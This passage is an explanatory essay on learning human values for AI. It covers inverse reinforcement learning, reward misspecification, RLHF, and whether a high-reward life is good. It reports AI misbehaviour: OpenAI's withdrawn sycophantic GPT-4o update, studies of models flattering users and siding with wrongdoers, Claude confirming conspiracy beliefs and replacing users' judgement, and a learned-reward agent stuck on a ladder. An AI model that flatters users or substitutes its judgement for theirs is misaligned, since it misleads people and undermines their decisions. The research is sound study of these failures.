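The coffee-hater comes from reversing both the sensible planner and the reward function, and the two reversals cancel out. All four explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so more observation can't separate them. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows what she would do in every state. Asking her doesn't help either, because her answer is also behaviour. A coffee-hater who always acted against her own interests would tell her assistant that she loves coffee.

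Scientists often prefer the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any explanation has to contain the behaviour. The fixed routine adds almost nothing to that, since the program only has to record what she does and set her reward to 0. A realistic account also has to describe her biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would include many such facts, with numbers, so it would be longer than the routine. The account in which she hates coffee is about as long as the realistic one, because it only adds a couple of minus signs.

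A preference for simplicity would therefore favour the routine, and it wouldn't help an assistant tell whether she wants coffee or hates it. Without other assumptions, the assistant can't rule out high regret by acting cautiously either. Regret is the gap between what the assistant achieved and the best it could have achieved. Whatever the assistant does, some reward function that fits her behaviour would make its regret at least half as large as the worst possible regret.

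The claim that the useless explanations are among the shortest depends on using a programming language that can express operations like reversing a sign briefly, which most can. The claim that realistic explanations are longer is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples. Nobody seriously believes that the commuter hates coffee, but the result is important because it shows that we can't rule that out from her behaviour alone. We also rely on assumptions we already have, which the designers of an AI would have to build in.

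Armstrong and Mindermann call such starting points normative assumptions. They think people must share many of them, since people often agree about who is being irrational. One such assumption, that people get what they like more often than by chance, would rule out the coffee-hater. It wouldn't settle whether the smoker's purchases are lapses, and people agree less on questions like that. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

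### Wrong models of the chooser

In practice, researchers usually fix the planner in advance. The simplest model assumes that people always take the best action. A second, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that they take better actions more often:

probability of an action ∝ e^(βQ)

Q is the long-run reward the action leads to, and β measures how reliably the person chooses well. If β is 1 and Q is 1 higher for turning left than for turning right, the commuter turns left 73% of the time. If Q is 4 higher, she turns left 98% of the time. A third model assumes that people give up some reward to keep their behaviour varied.

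Skalse and Abate worked out how far real behaviour can differ from each model before the inferred reward function goes wrong. Under the model of perfect choice, any difference can make it wrong. Under Boltzmann rationality, the learner can still identify the best policy if the person tries every action occasionally and takes the best one most often, whatever the exact probabilities. But the learner can rank all policies correctly only if the person follows the Boltzmann formula exactly, although it may have the wrong value for β. The smoker may not meet even the looser condition. If not smoking would be best for her but she buys cigarettes on most days, the learner will infer that buying them is best.

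None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor. Suppose the learner assumes that γ is 0.9 and learns the reward function with the bonus at the right-hand door, but the commuter's own discount factor is 0.5. With her discount factor, the learned function makes the right-hand café worth 18 + 0.5 × (6 − 20) = 11 and the left-hand one worth 5. But the coffee itself is worth only 3 to her on the right and 5 on the left, so an assistant that used the learned function would take her to the wrong café. If Φ is 1,000 instead of 20, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor is enough to cause the same mistake.

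In the 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate counted two reward functions as either equivalent or not, so they couldn't distinguish small errors from large ones. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they use a distance measure that equals 0 when two functions rank all policies the same way. They conclude that very mild mistakes about how people choose can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function.

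These results describe what can go wrong, and a sensible learner would often avoid the worst of it. For example, a learner that preferred small numbers would not invent a bonus of 1,000 for reaching a door. Skalse and Abate also note that some of their negative results may not hold if the true reward function has a known, restricted form. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of the chooser produced large errors in the inferred reward, but more accurate models reduced them. It also cites a finding that a learner can fail catastrophically if it is wrong about which options the person had, as an assistant would be if it didn't know that the labels on the coffee flasks had been swapped.

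### Vegetables or ice cream

Small errors in a reward function are especially dangerous when they lead it to treat a means as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) begins with a woman called Alice who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may love ice cream but choose vegetables for her health. Her assistant should cook vegetables more often in the first case, but look for a healthier kind of ice cream in the second.

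Common methods of learning from choices can't tell these cases apart. They give each option a score and assume that people choose according to a logistic model:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The chance that the person picks A is 50% when the scores are equal and 88% when A is ahead by 2 points. The options are often short clips of behaviour, and a clip's score is the sum of the rewards in it.

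*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a case in which this scoring fails. A robot moves around a grid and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the top right corner, and 0 everywhere else. In one clip it moves towards the corner and in another it moves away, but it doesn't reach the corner in either. Both clips have a total reward of 0, so the model predicts that people will choose between them at random. Real people would choose the clip in which the robot gets closer. A learner that uses this model can only fit that choice by assigning reward to squares near the corner. It therefore treats value, which includes reward that people expect later, as reward.

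### The airport queue

Marklund and colleagues constructed an example in which rewarding an AI for getting closer to what people want is disastrous. The example has three states: a common state with a reward of 0, an instrumental goal with a reward of −1 and a terminal goal with a large reward, M. You could think of them as ordinary life, an airport queue and a holiday.

In ordinary life and in the queue, an agent can stay for as long as it likes or try to move on. Each attempt to leave ordinary life succeeds with a small probability ε. Moving on from the queue leads straight to the holiday, which lasts one step before the agent returns to ordinary life.

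Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. A round trip takes 102 steps on average, with 100 in ordinary life, one in the queue and one on holiday. It earns 100 − 1 = 99, or about 0.97 per step, and no policy does better. The worst policy is to join the queue and stay there, which earns −1 per step.

Suppose an assistant uses a proxy reward function that is correct except that it gives 5 for each step in the queue. Under the proxy, the reward for a round trip totals 105 over 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, while the reward for staying in the queue is 5 per step. The assistant therefore keeps its user in the queue forever, at a true reward of −1 per step, even though the proxy gives 20 times as much reward for the holiday. Any proxy reward above about 0.99 for the queue would have the same effect.

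Marklund and colleagues define a degree of conflation for errors like this. The proxy r̂ conflates reward and value if

cr̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV

Here r is the true reward, and V is the value of each state, which is the total reward beyond the long-run average that will follow from it under the best policy. The degree of conflation, β, is greater than 0 and at most 1, and is unrelated to the β in Boltzmann rationality. The positive number c and the number k only allow for a change of scale, which doesn't affect the ranking of policies.

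If ordinary life has a value of 0, the holiday's value is 100 − 0.97 = 99.03, because the agent gets a reward of 100 in one step, compared with an average of 0.97, and then returns to ordinary life. The queue gives a reward of −1 and takes one step to reach the holiday, so its value is −1 − 0.97 + 99.03 = 97.06. The queue is unpleasant but almost as valuable as the holiday, because it leads there.

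| Reward function | Reward for the queue | Reward for the holiday | Average for round trips | Average for staying in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1 | 100 | 0.97 | −1 |
| Proxy with 1% conflation | −0.02 | 99.99 | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| Proxy with 3% conflation | 1.94 | 99.97 | 1.00 | 1.94 |
| Value treated as reward (100% conflation) | 97.06 | 99.03 | 1.92 | 97.06 |

With these numbers, round trips still look best at 1% conflation, but staying in the queue looks best once conflation passes about 2%. Theorem 1 in the paper generalizes this. For any degree of conflation, if M is large enough and ε is small enough, every policy that maximizes the proxy earns a true average of −1. The proof requires ε to be below β/3 and M to be above 9/β², which for 3% conflation means an M of more than 10,000. The table shows that the proxy can fail at a much smaller M.

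### Learning the wrong reward from choices

The other two theorems connect the example to the logistic model. In Theorem 2, a person compares pairs of one-step clips, and both clips in a pair start in the same state. She judges each clip by the reward in its starting state plus the value of its final state. The starting reward is the same for both clips, so her choices depend only on the values of the final states. The learner models her as adding up rewards, so it fits her choices by giving each final state a reward that matches its value. If the comparisons link all the states and there is unlimited data, the learned reward function equals the value function, apart from a constant. The last row of the table shows this result.

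Theorem 3 draws the consequence for the three-state example. An agent that maximizes the reward function learned in this way will stay in the queue whenever

M > (1 + ε + ε²) / (1 − ε²)

If ε is 0.01, the method fails whenever M is greater than about 1.01. The holiday is worth pursuing only if M is above 1, so the method fails in practically every case where the person wants to go. Longer clips would contain more actual reward, so the learner would recover a mixture of reward and value, but Marklund and colleagues say the agent would still end up severely misaligned.

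The assumption of unlimited data matters less than it might seem. The queue's value exceeds that of ordinary life by 97, so the person would choose the queue practically every time, and a learner with limited data could tell only that the difference was large. But even a learned difference of 1 would keep the agent in the queue, provided the learner had correctly estimated the small difference between the queue and the holiday.

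In the published version of 2026, Marklund and colleagues proved Theorem 1 only for the three-state example, and they think their definition of conflation is probably too strict to hold exactly in real settings. They expect trouble when people can only rarely reach the most rewarding states and an agent can repeatedly visit a valuable but unrewarding state. The commuter's coffee wouldn't meet the first condition, because she can have another tomorrow.

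The video game *Montezuma's Revenge* does meet both. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and finishing the level ends the game. In a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, an agent trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. A video of the game shows the learned reward rising as the agent climbs, which suggests that the system had learned value instead of reward.

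Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists often begin by asking a patient to resist an urge, such as washing her hands, for perhaps a minute, and then lengthen the delay. A system that had learned to treat a short delay as good in itself might ask for one-minute delays forever, especially because a cured patient would stop coming. Its makers would notice and fix this fault, but the next intermediate step could cause the same problem.

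### Separating ends from means

One remedy is to put expected reward into the model of choice. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) propose scoring a clip by the rewards in it plus the value of the state where it ends, and Van Roy notes that a learner can estimate both from people's choices. This would let an assistant keep Alice's goals while correcting her beliefs about vegetables. However, the rewards cancel out in the one-step clips of Theorem 2, so the learner could recover them only from longer clips or by assuming that the person's values follow correctly from her rewards. The proposal also doesn't address the possibility that people may see only part of what an AI does.

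W. Bradley Knox and colleagues work with regret instead. On this model, people judge an action by how far it falls short of the best one available, a quantity called its advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The best action always has an advantage of 0, and every worse action has a negative one. In the airport example, staying in the queue has an advantage of −1.97. Even if the learner mistakes advantages for rewards, the agent will avoid the penalty and go on holiday. Using the advantage as a reward is a case of potential shaping, with V as the potential, so the best policy stays the same. Some evidence suggests that people do give feedback like this. In work by Ho and colleagues, people often rated an action against the best possible action rather than by its immediate reward.

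The protection seems to be fragile. According to Marklund and colleagues, Knox and colleagues found in 2024 that agents did poorly on a set of test tasks when the learned function only approximated the advantage. The regret model also assumes that the person knows the best action. A commuter who has never heard of the better café in the next street won't regret going to her usual one.

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* suggests working out which things a person values for the sake of other things. In its example, a woman called Miriam gets a flu vaccination, and a standard learner would infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. The paper proposes that an outcome's value to a person is its intrinsic value plus the difference they believe it makes to the other outcomes they care about.

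Suppose having flu is worth −100 to Miriam, and she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%, a reduction worth 6. If a sore arm is worth −2, being vaccinated has a value of 4, so she gets the vaccine. A second dose the next day would hardly change her risk and would give her another sore arm. An assistant that understood this wouldn't book one, but one that had learned a reward of 4 for each vaccination might.

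The same reasoning can cover choices a person has never faced. Most people have never shown by their behaviour that they don't want a scorpion in the bedroom, but anyone who knows they value their health can infer it. This is an advantage over methods that rely on behaviour alone, but the AI has to know what the person believes and find out which values are basic. The paper argues for the approach and gives a formula, but doesn't test it on anyone.

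### Modelling bias and teaching the learner

Putting known human biases into the planner can also improve inference. The model by Evans and colleagues, which attributes some of a smoker's purchases to temptation, can represent people who discount the future hyperbolically. Such a person values a reward R delayed by D days at R/(1 + kD), where k measures her impatience.

Suppose k is 1, a cigarette is worth 5 to the smoker, and not having smoked is worth 12 to her two days later. Five days in advance, the cigarette counts for 5/6, or 0.83, and the later benefit counts for 12/8, or 1.5, so she plans not to smoke. At the kiosk, the cigarette counts for the full 5 and the benefit for 12/3, or 4, so she buys a pack. With exponential discounting, she would prefer the same option however far in advance she chose. A learner that assumed exponential discounting would therefore have to treat either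 her plan or her purchase as random error. If she bought cigarettes often enough, it would conclude that she valued them more. The hyperbolic model can explain both the plan and the purchase with the same rewards.

Evans and colleagues showed that a learner can infer particular biases and preferences together, but the designer has to specify the biases first. That specification is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to have a system learn the planner from data and learn the reward function in a separate step. Skalse and Abate report that Shah's team ran into significant practical difficulties.

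In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the game with the paperclips and staples, the person can also teach the robot what she wants. If she makes two paperclips, the robot makes 90 more, and the total is worth 92θ to her, where θ measures how far she favours paperclips. If she makes one of each item, the robot makes 50 more of each, and the total is worth 51. She should therefore make two paperclips only if θ is above about 0.55. A robot that assumes she is teaching it will draw a false conclusion if she makes two paperclips without thinking about the robot. The game also assumes that the person knows her own preferences, which may not be true of the smoker.

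The robot's uncertainty is still useful, because a robot that thought its user might dislike airport queues would ask before keeping her in one. But this works only if the robot takes that possibility seriously. A robot with the wrong model of how people choose becomes more confident as it sees more choices, and under the conditions of Theorem 2 it would end up certain that the queue was rewarding.

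### Estimating reward from the brain

All these methods start from behaviour, but the *NeuroAI for AI Safety* roadmap includes proposals to estimate reward signals from neural data. Armstrong and Mindermann's result doesn't rule this out, because it concerns only what can be inferred from behaviour. Neural data could also reveal the human reward function in Butlin's sense, which inverse reinforcement learning does not aim to recover.

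In principle, the prediction-error formula shows how this could work. If dopamine neurons signal δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), then

r = δ − γV(s′) + V(s)

A researcher who could measure the error signal and the brain's value estimates could calculate the reward. Measuring dopamine alone would give the wrong answer. In a trained monkey, dopamine neurons respond to the light but not the juice, so the light would look rewarding and the juice worthless. Including the value estimates gives the correct reward when the juice arrives, r = 0 − 0 + 1 = 1. The error signal is a shaped version of the reward, with the brain's value estimates as the potential.

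The method therefore assumes that dopamine neurons carry a single prediction error, which is disputed. It also assumes that researchers can find the matching value estimates and know the discount factor, and it requires recordings from deep in the brain. An assistant on the commuter's phone doesn't have those recordings, so for now it would have to rely on research on other brains and on what she does and says.

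## What do today's language models learn from human feedback?

The assistant on the commuter's phone would probably be a language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude. It learns a lot about people from the text it trains on, but its developers shape its behaviour largely by using people's judgements of its answers. They usually do this through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In June 2026, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale called RLHF the dominant approach to alignment, but noted that companies reveal little about how they use it.

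### From comparisons to a score

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. At this point it can continue a document but doesn't behave like an assistant. Developers then train it on examples of good answers written by people or other models, and after that on comparisons between answers.

Suppose the smoker hasn't smoked for three weeks and asks a chatbot whether she can have one cigarette at a party tonight. The model produces two answers:

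- Answer A congratulates her and tells her that one cigarette won't hurt.
- Answer B congratulates her, warns that one cigarette could restart the habit and offers to help her plan the evening.

A rater reads two answers and picks the better one. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick report in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) that this was the basic method, though some developers had raters rank several answers or score them from 1 to 5. The raters for the most popular models were paid professionals, usually with detailed instructions about which styles and values to favour.

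The rater's choice shows how she judges a text about the problem of a smoker she doesn't know, and the smoker has no say in it. The choice may not even show what the rater prefers, since she may be following her instructions rather than her own values. Lambert and colleagues leave open which of the two raters follow.

The pick also leaves out most of what the rater thought. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that it doesn't record her reasons, how strongly she felt, or whether she was thinking of her own taste or the public good. A rater who picks B because it is more accurate leaves the same record as one who found A too chatty. In the survey answers they analysed, people often distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do on request, a distinction raters can't express by choosing between two texts.

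The developers then use the picks to fit a reward model. This is usually a language model with a changed final layer, so that it gives each answer a single number instead of writing text. It relies on the same logistic model of choice that failed to tell Alice's love of vegetables from her concern for her health. Training adjusts the scores to make this quantity as small as possible:

loss = log(1 + e^−(score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer))

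Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 0. If the rater picked A, the loss is 0.13. If she picked B, the loss is 2.13, and training will raise B's score and lower A's. With many raters, of whom 60% pick A, the average loss is smallest when A's score exceeds B's by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Lambert and colleagues report that reward models in early published work agreed with people on roughly 60 to 75% of comparisons.

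In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores each finished answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nothing that happens after the answer ends affects its score. If the smoker has one cigarette at the party and is back to a pack a day by Friday, answer A's score accounts for the relapse only if the raters foresaw it. Training can also turn a slight majority preference into the model's only answer. A lead of 0.41 reflects a split of 60 to 40, but a language model that fully maximized the score would give answer A every time.

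Some developers use direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The data are still people's choices between texts.

### Whose reward is it?

The "reward" in "reward model" is the language model's reward, not whatever people find rewarding. It drives the language model's learning in roughly the way that an innate liking for sugar drives a child's. Lambert and colleagues use the name because the score is a target for optimization, which they contrast with an accurate representation of human values. They quote an older account that compares the rewards in reinforcement learning to animals' primary rewards. A reward model's scores come instead from the judgements of paid raters. Those judgements may shift as a rater works through a long list of examples, whereas in the standard theory the same action in the same state should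 earn the same reward.

Nobody measures what the rater finds rewarding. She may enjoy answer A more but still pick B because she was instructed to put health first, and the reward model will then learn to score B higher. The scores are even less informative about the smoker's reward function, since the smoker supplied none of the data. RLHF therefore isn't an attempt to carry out the proposal Butlin discusses, and we can't learn much from its successes or failures about whether a person's reward function would be a good target.

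In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert notes that papers on RLHF don't always separate the value estimates of reinforcement learning from values in the moral sense. He adds that practitioners mostly use RLHF to improve a model's performance on particular skills, and rarely measure how closely the model matches particular values.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

Language models can learn from their users as well as from paid raters. ChatGPT's users can give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and in April 2025 OpenAI added these ratings to the training of an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its written guidelines, and whether users like them.

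The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. At the time, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's tests before the launch had mostly looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to trust the users. Users' approval had helped both to train the model and to clear it for release, and a test of whether people like a model won't detect sycophancy if people like flattery.

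OpenAI's account doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The update combined several changes, including to the model's memory of past conversations, and the company published no measurements of their separate effects. Its early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, admits that "we focused too much on short-term feedback" and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would bring the signal closer to what people endorse later. The smoker might give answer A a thumbs-up on her way to the party and wish a week later that she had got answer B. But to use her later view, the company has to decide when to ask her and what to ask.

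### Experiments with flattering answers

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how sycophantic answers affect people. They first measured how often 11 language models approved of things that users said they had done or planned to do, and found that the models approved 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The Decoder describes a case in which someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate. The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025, so the percentages may not hold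 for newer models.

Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States followed. In two of them, participants imagined they had written one of four such posts and read a reply that either backed them or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 participants each recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that took one of these two positions.

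An earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), gives detailed ratings for the live chats and for one of the experiments with imagined disputes. The table shows how many points higher or lower each rating was with the flattering version than with the critical one. The trust scale ran from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

| What participants rated | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Their own dispute (800 people) |
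|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the answers | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the AI's ability | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

People gave higher ratings to the answers that left them surer of themselves and less willing to make peace. A reward model trained on those ratings would learn to favour such answers. In the other experiment with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues told some of the 801 participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Flattery affected both groups' judgements in much the same way, so labelling replies as AI-written probably wouldn't protect anyone.

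The study's design makes it hard to tell how much of this is due to flattery. The researchers instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and they didn't include a neutral chatbot for comparison. Participants' ratings may reflect a dislike of harsh criticism as much as a liking for flattery, and the criticism may have made some of them feel more in the wrong than they should have.

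It is also unclear who was right in the live chats, because the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts. Participants who talked to the critical chatbot rated themselves at about 4.2 out of 7 for being in the right, and those who talked to the flattering one at about 5.2, but nobody knows which rating is more accurate. In the imagined disputes, the forum's readers had agreed on who was at fault, but the participants had nothing at stake. In every experiment, participants answered right after reading or chatting, and the researchers didn't follow up to see who apologized.

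### How users rate conversations that may harm them

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines conversations from ordinary use of Claude. The researchers were from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and two other institutions. They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace users' value judgements with the AI's, or lead users to act against their values. By "values" they mean deeper principles that guide a person across many situations, which is close to considered values.

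A language model rated how serious this potential was in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. It rated the potential to distort beliefs as severe in 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300. It found at least moderate potential of some kind in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In some of the worst cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were the target of a conspiracy. In others, it wrote romantic messages for users, who apparently sent them word for word.

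To see whether users minded, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. In a smaller number of conversations, the user seemed to have come to harm. Among these users, those who appeared to have adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings, but those who had acted against their own values gave ratings well below average. Some of the latter group wrote things like "it wasn't me" about a message that Claude had drafted.

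The low ratings are partly due to the method. The researchers often identified these cases by users' expressions of regret, and someone who regrets taking advice is unlikely to rate it highly. The high ratings from users with false beliefs are more informative. A person who believes in a conspiracy doesn't know she is mistaken, so developers can't learn of the mistake from her rating. Asking her a month later would help only if she had realized her mistake by then.

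Users chose whether to give these ratings, and each rating covers a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated different answers, and a frightened or lonely person may simply have been grateful for the company. The sorting was also rough. The language model's severity rating was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels.

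Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model (another name for a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement, collected 32 answers to each and had the preference model choose the best from samples of increasing size. As the samples grew, the share of chosen answers that took over the user's judgement would rise if the model favoured them and fall if it penalized them, but it hardly changed. Training with this preference model would therefore be safer than training on users' thumbs-up alone, but it would do little to discourage Claude from taking over users' judgement.

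### Putting the target in writing

A company can also write down how its model should behave, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec and Anthropic does in its constitution. In January 2026, Sharma and colleagues reported that training now often uses artificial examples generated from such documents, although human feedback still has a central role. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that the Model Spec supplies "baseline principles and instructions" and that users' ratings help teach the model how to apply them.

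Developers can use written principles to direct a model to serve something other than a user's immediate wishes. OpenAI's Model Spec discourages sycophancy and includes principles of honesty and transparency, so a model that follows it will sometimes disappoint a person who wants praise. OpenAI also lets users adjust the model's manner with their own instructions where it considers this safe, so the user's wishes count within limits that the company sets. Anthropic's older formula of "helpful, honest, and harmless" also combines the user's wishes with other aims. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale suggest that "helpful" stands for usefulness to the user and "harmless" for social norms, with "honest" somewhere between them.

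Principles can also identify what is wrong with an answer. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) uses philosophers' distinction between thin concepts, such as "good" and "bad", and thick ones, such as "honest" and "cruel", which describe a thing as well as judging it. A thumbs-down on answer A is thin because it could mean that the answer was false, too long or too cheerful. A rule against telling people what they want to hear specifies the fault, and a model could apply it to a question about gambling or a business plan.

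But a document changes a model's behaviour only through the training and testing that the company bases on it. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering update.

### Feedback from another model

Developers can apply written principles at scale by replacing the human rater with a language model. They give the model a principle and two answers and ask which answer fits the principle better. They then train a preference model on its choices, as they would with a human rater's. This method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and Anthropic's version is called Constitutional AI. The early version used a short list of principles, some of which drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. One principle was to choose the response least likely to seem harmful or offensive to a non-Western audience.

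For the smoker's question, the principle might be to choose the answer that is better for the user's health. The judging model would pick B without a rater reading either answer. People's values would still affect the judgment in two ways. Whoever wrote the principle believed that health matters, and Butlin's classification treats that belief as an evaluative attitude, not a choice between texts. The judging model also learned what "health" and "harm" mean from human writing, and often from earlier training on human feedback.

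Neither of these is connected to the smoker. A principle can reflect more thought than a quick pick, but a company's staff usually does that thinking. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found only one attempt to involve the public in writing a constitution, and it was limited to US citizens. If the smoker has decided that she would rather smoke at parties than give up altogether, a judging model that favours B won't detect that.

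Sharma and colleagues argue that an AI risks disempowering a user if it substitutes its own value judgements for hers, even if it means well. They think it should help her work out what she values. Their view calls for an answer C, which asks the smoker whether she still wants to quit before advising her about the party. Whether training would produce that answer depends on the raters, since one who wanted a direct reply might mark it down as evasive.

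## Would a life high in reward be a good life?

Butlin proposes a criterion for choosing what an AI should learn about a person. A set of her values is a good alignment target only if a life that scored highly on a measure derived from those values would be good for her. The smoker's cravings fail this test because a life that satisfied as many of them as possible would involve heavy smoking and would probably be short.

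The criterion is demanding because it covers every life that scores highly, including lives that nobody has lived yet. A measure that works for ordinary lives may fail once an AI looks for the highest possible score, much as exam marks stop being a fair guide to what pupils know once teachers start drilling them in past papers.

### What makes a life good

Philosophers disagree about what is good for a person. Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks suffering. Desire-satisfaction theorists think it goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants, or what she would want if she knew more. Objective-list theorists think some things are good for her whether or not she wants or enjoys them.

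Suppose a man is happy because he believes that his friends love him, when they secretly despise him. A hedonist would say that his life lacks nothing. A desire-satisfaction theorist would disagree, because the man wants real friends and doesn't have them. So would anyone who includes friendship on an objective list of what makes a life good.

Butlin doesn't choose between the theories. As a rough test, he uses a list of goods that he summarizes from a 2016 survey by the philosopher Guy Fletcher:

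- Experiential goods: pleasure, happiness and aesthetic experience.
- Social goods: friendship and virtue.
- Perfectionist goods, which involve using human abilities well: knowledge, achievement, the development of one's abilities, rational activity, and excellence in play, work and agency.

People who reject objective-list theories can still use the list, because most of the things on it are usually pleasant and most people want them. A life that lacked nearly all of them would look bad on any of the three theories.

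### The case for reward functions

A person learns her other values from her reward function, and what she learns depends on where she happens to live and whom she meets. The commuter might never have come to care about crosswords or her friend Anna if she had grown up in another town. An AI that promoted only her learned values would treat these accidents as fixed. The woman who says she doesn't want to study because her town has no college has adapted her desires to what was available, but her innate dispositions haven't changed. If people find learning rewarding from birth, her reward function gives an AI a reason to tell her about a course, even though her words and choices don't.

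False beliefs also do less damage to a reward function than to desires. The man was persuaded that a useless supplement would help his heart, but his innate dislike of being ill didn't change, so an AI that served this dislike would stop ordering the capsules. False beliefs can still affect some rewards, though. If Byrnes is right that social rewards depend on how a person understands her situation, the commuter will find it rewarding to believe that a colleague admires her work even if the colleague is only being polite.

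According to Butlin, if people can get a lot of social reward only from real friendships and family relationships, a high-reward life would include good relationships, plenty of food and little physical suffering. He thinks happiness would presumably follow if the life was good in other ways. The goods most likely to be missing are perfectionist ones. Someone who spent forty years at a comfortable resort with her friends and a good doctor might have a very rewarding life without learning or achieving anything.

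### Learning as a reward

The resort would be less rewarding if people also have innate rewards for learning. The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan argue that people have intrinsic motivation, which means that they do some things because the activity itself is interesting or enjoyable. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, and separately Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues, offer a partial explanation: progress in learning is itself rewarding. In a simple version,

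reward = error before − error after

Suppose the commuter is learning Italian and misunderstands 40% of the sentences in a podcast in March and 30% in April. Her reward is the drop of 10 percentage points. A podcast in her own language would give her no reward, because she has no errors to reduce, and a recording of static would give her none either, because she could never learn to predict it. Such a reward function would draw her towards things that are difficult but learnable, and away from them once she had mastered them.

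Animals behave somewhat like this. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) describes a 1957 experiment in which Dember, Earl and Paradise put rats in a figure-eight track. One loop had walls with horizontal stripes, which look much the same to a rat running past, and the other had walls with vertical stripes, which make a changing pattern. Rats that preferred the horizontal stripes at first later spent most of their time with the vertical ones, while rats that began with the vertical stripes rarely switched. In a second experiment, rats chose between horizontal stripes and plain walls and moved towards the stripes, so they evidently had no special liking for vertical lines. The researchers concluded that an animal gets used to a certain level of complexity and then prefers something slightly more complex.

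Researchers disagree about what kind of progress is rewarding. Schmidhuber thinks intrinsic motivation exists to improve a learner's ability to predict the world. Barto prefers the psychologist Robert White's 1959 idea that people and animals have a basic need to deal effectively with their surroundings. For Barto, prediction is useful because it helps with control, as when people who can't change the weather use the forecast to decide whether to take an umbrella. If only better prediction were rewarding, the commuter could get all the reward she needed from documentaries about sailing, but if control is rewarding too, she would have to learn to sail.

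Either way, Butlin concludes that a high-reward life would involve gaining knowledge and developing abilities. He adds that other innate rewards may account for the rest of intrinsic motivation. If so, such a life would also contain achievement and excellence. This suggestion is the best answer to the resort example, but it relies on rewards nobody has yet identified.

It also matters what a person learns. A phone game with an endless series of slightly harder levels offers constant progress, so an AI that maximized the reward for progress might keep the commuter playing for the rest of her life. She would get very good at the game, and she would be rewarded for her progress just as she would be for learning medicine, but few people would consider it much of an achievement. It is even harder to find an innate reward for virtue. Pride may help, but on Byrnes's account it comes from imagining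 other people's admiration, which people sometimes get for behaving badly.

### The learner inside the head

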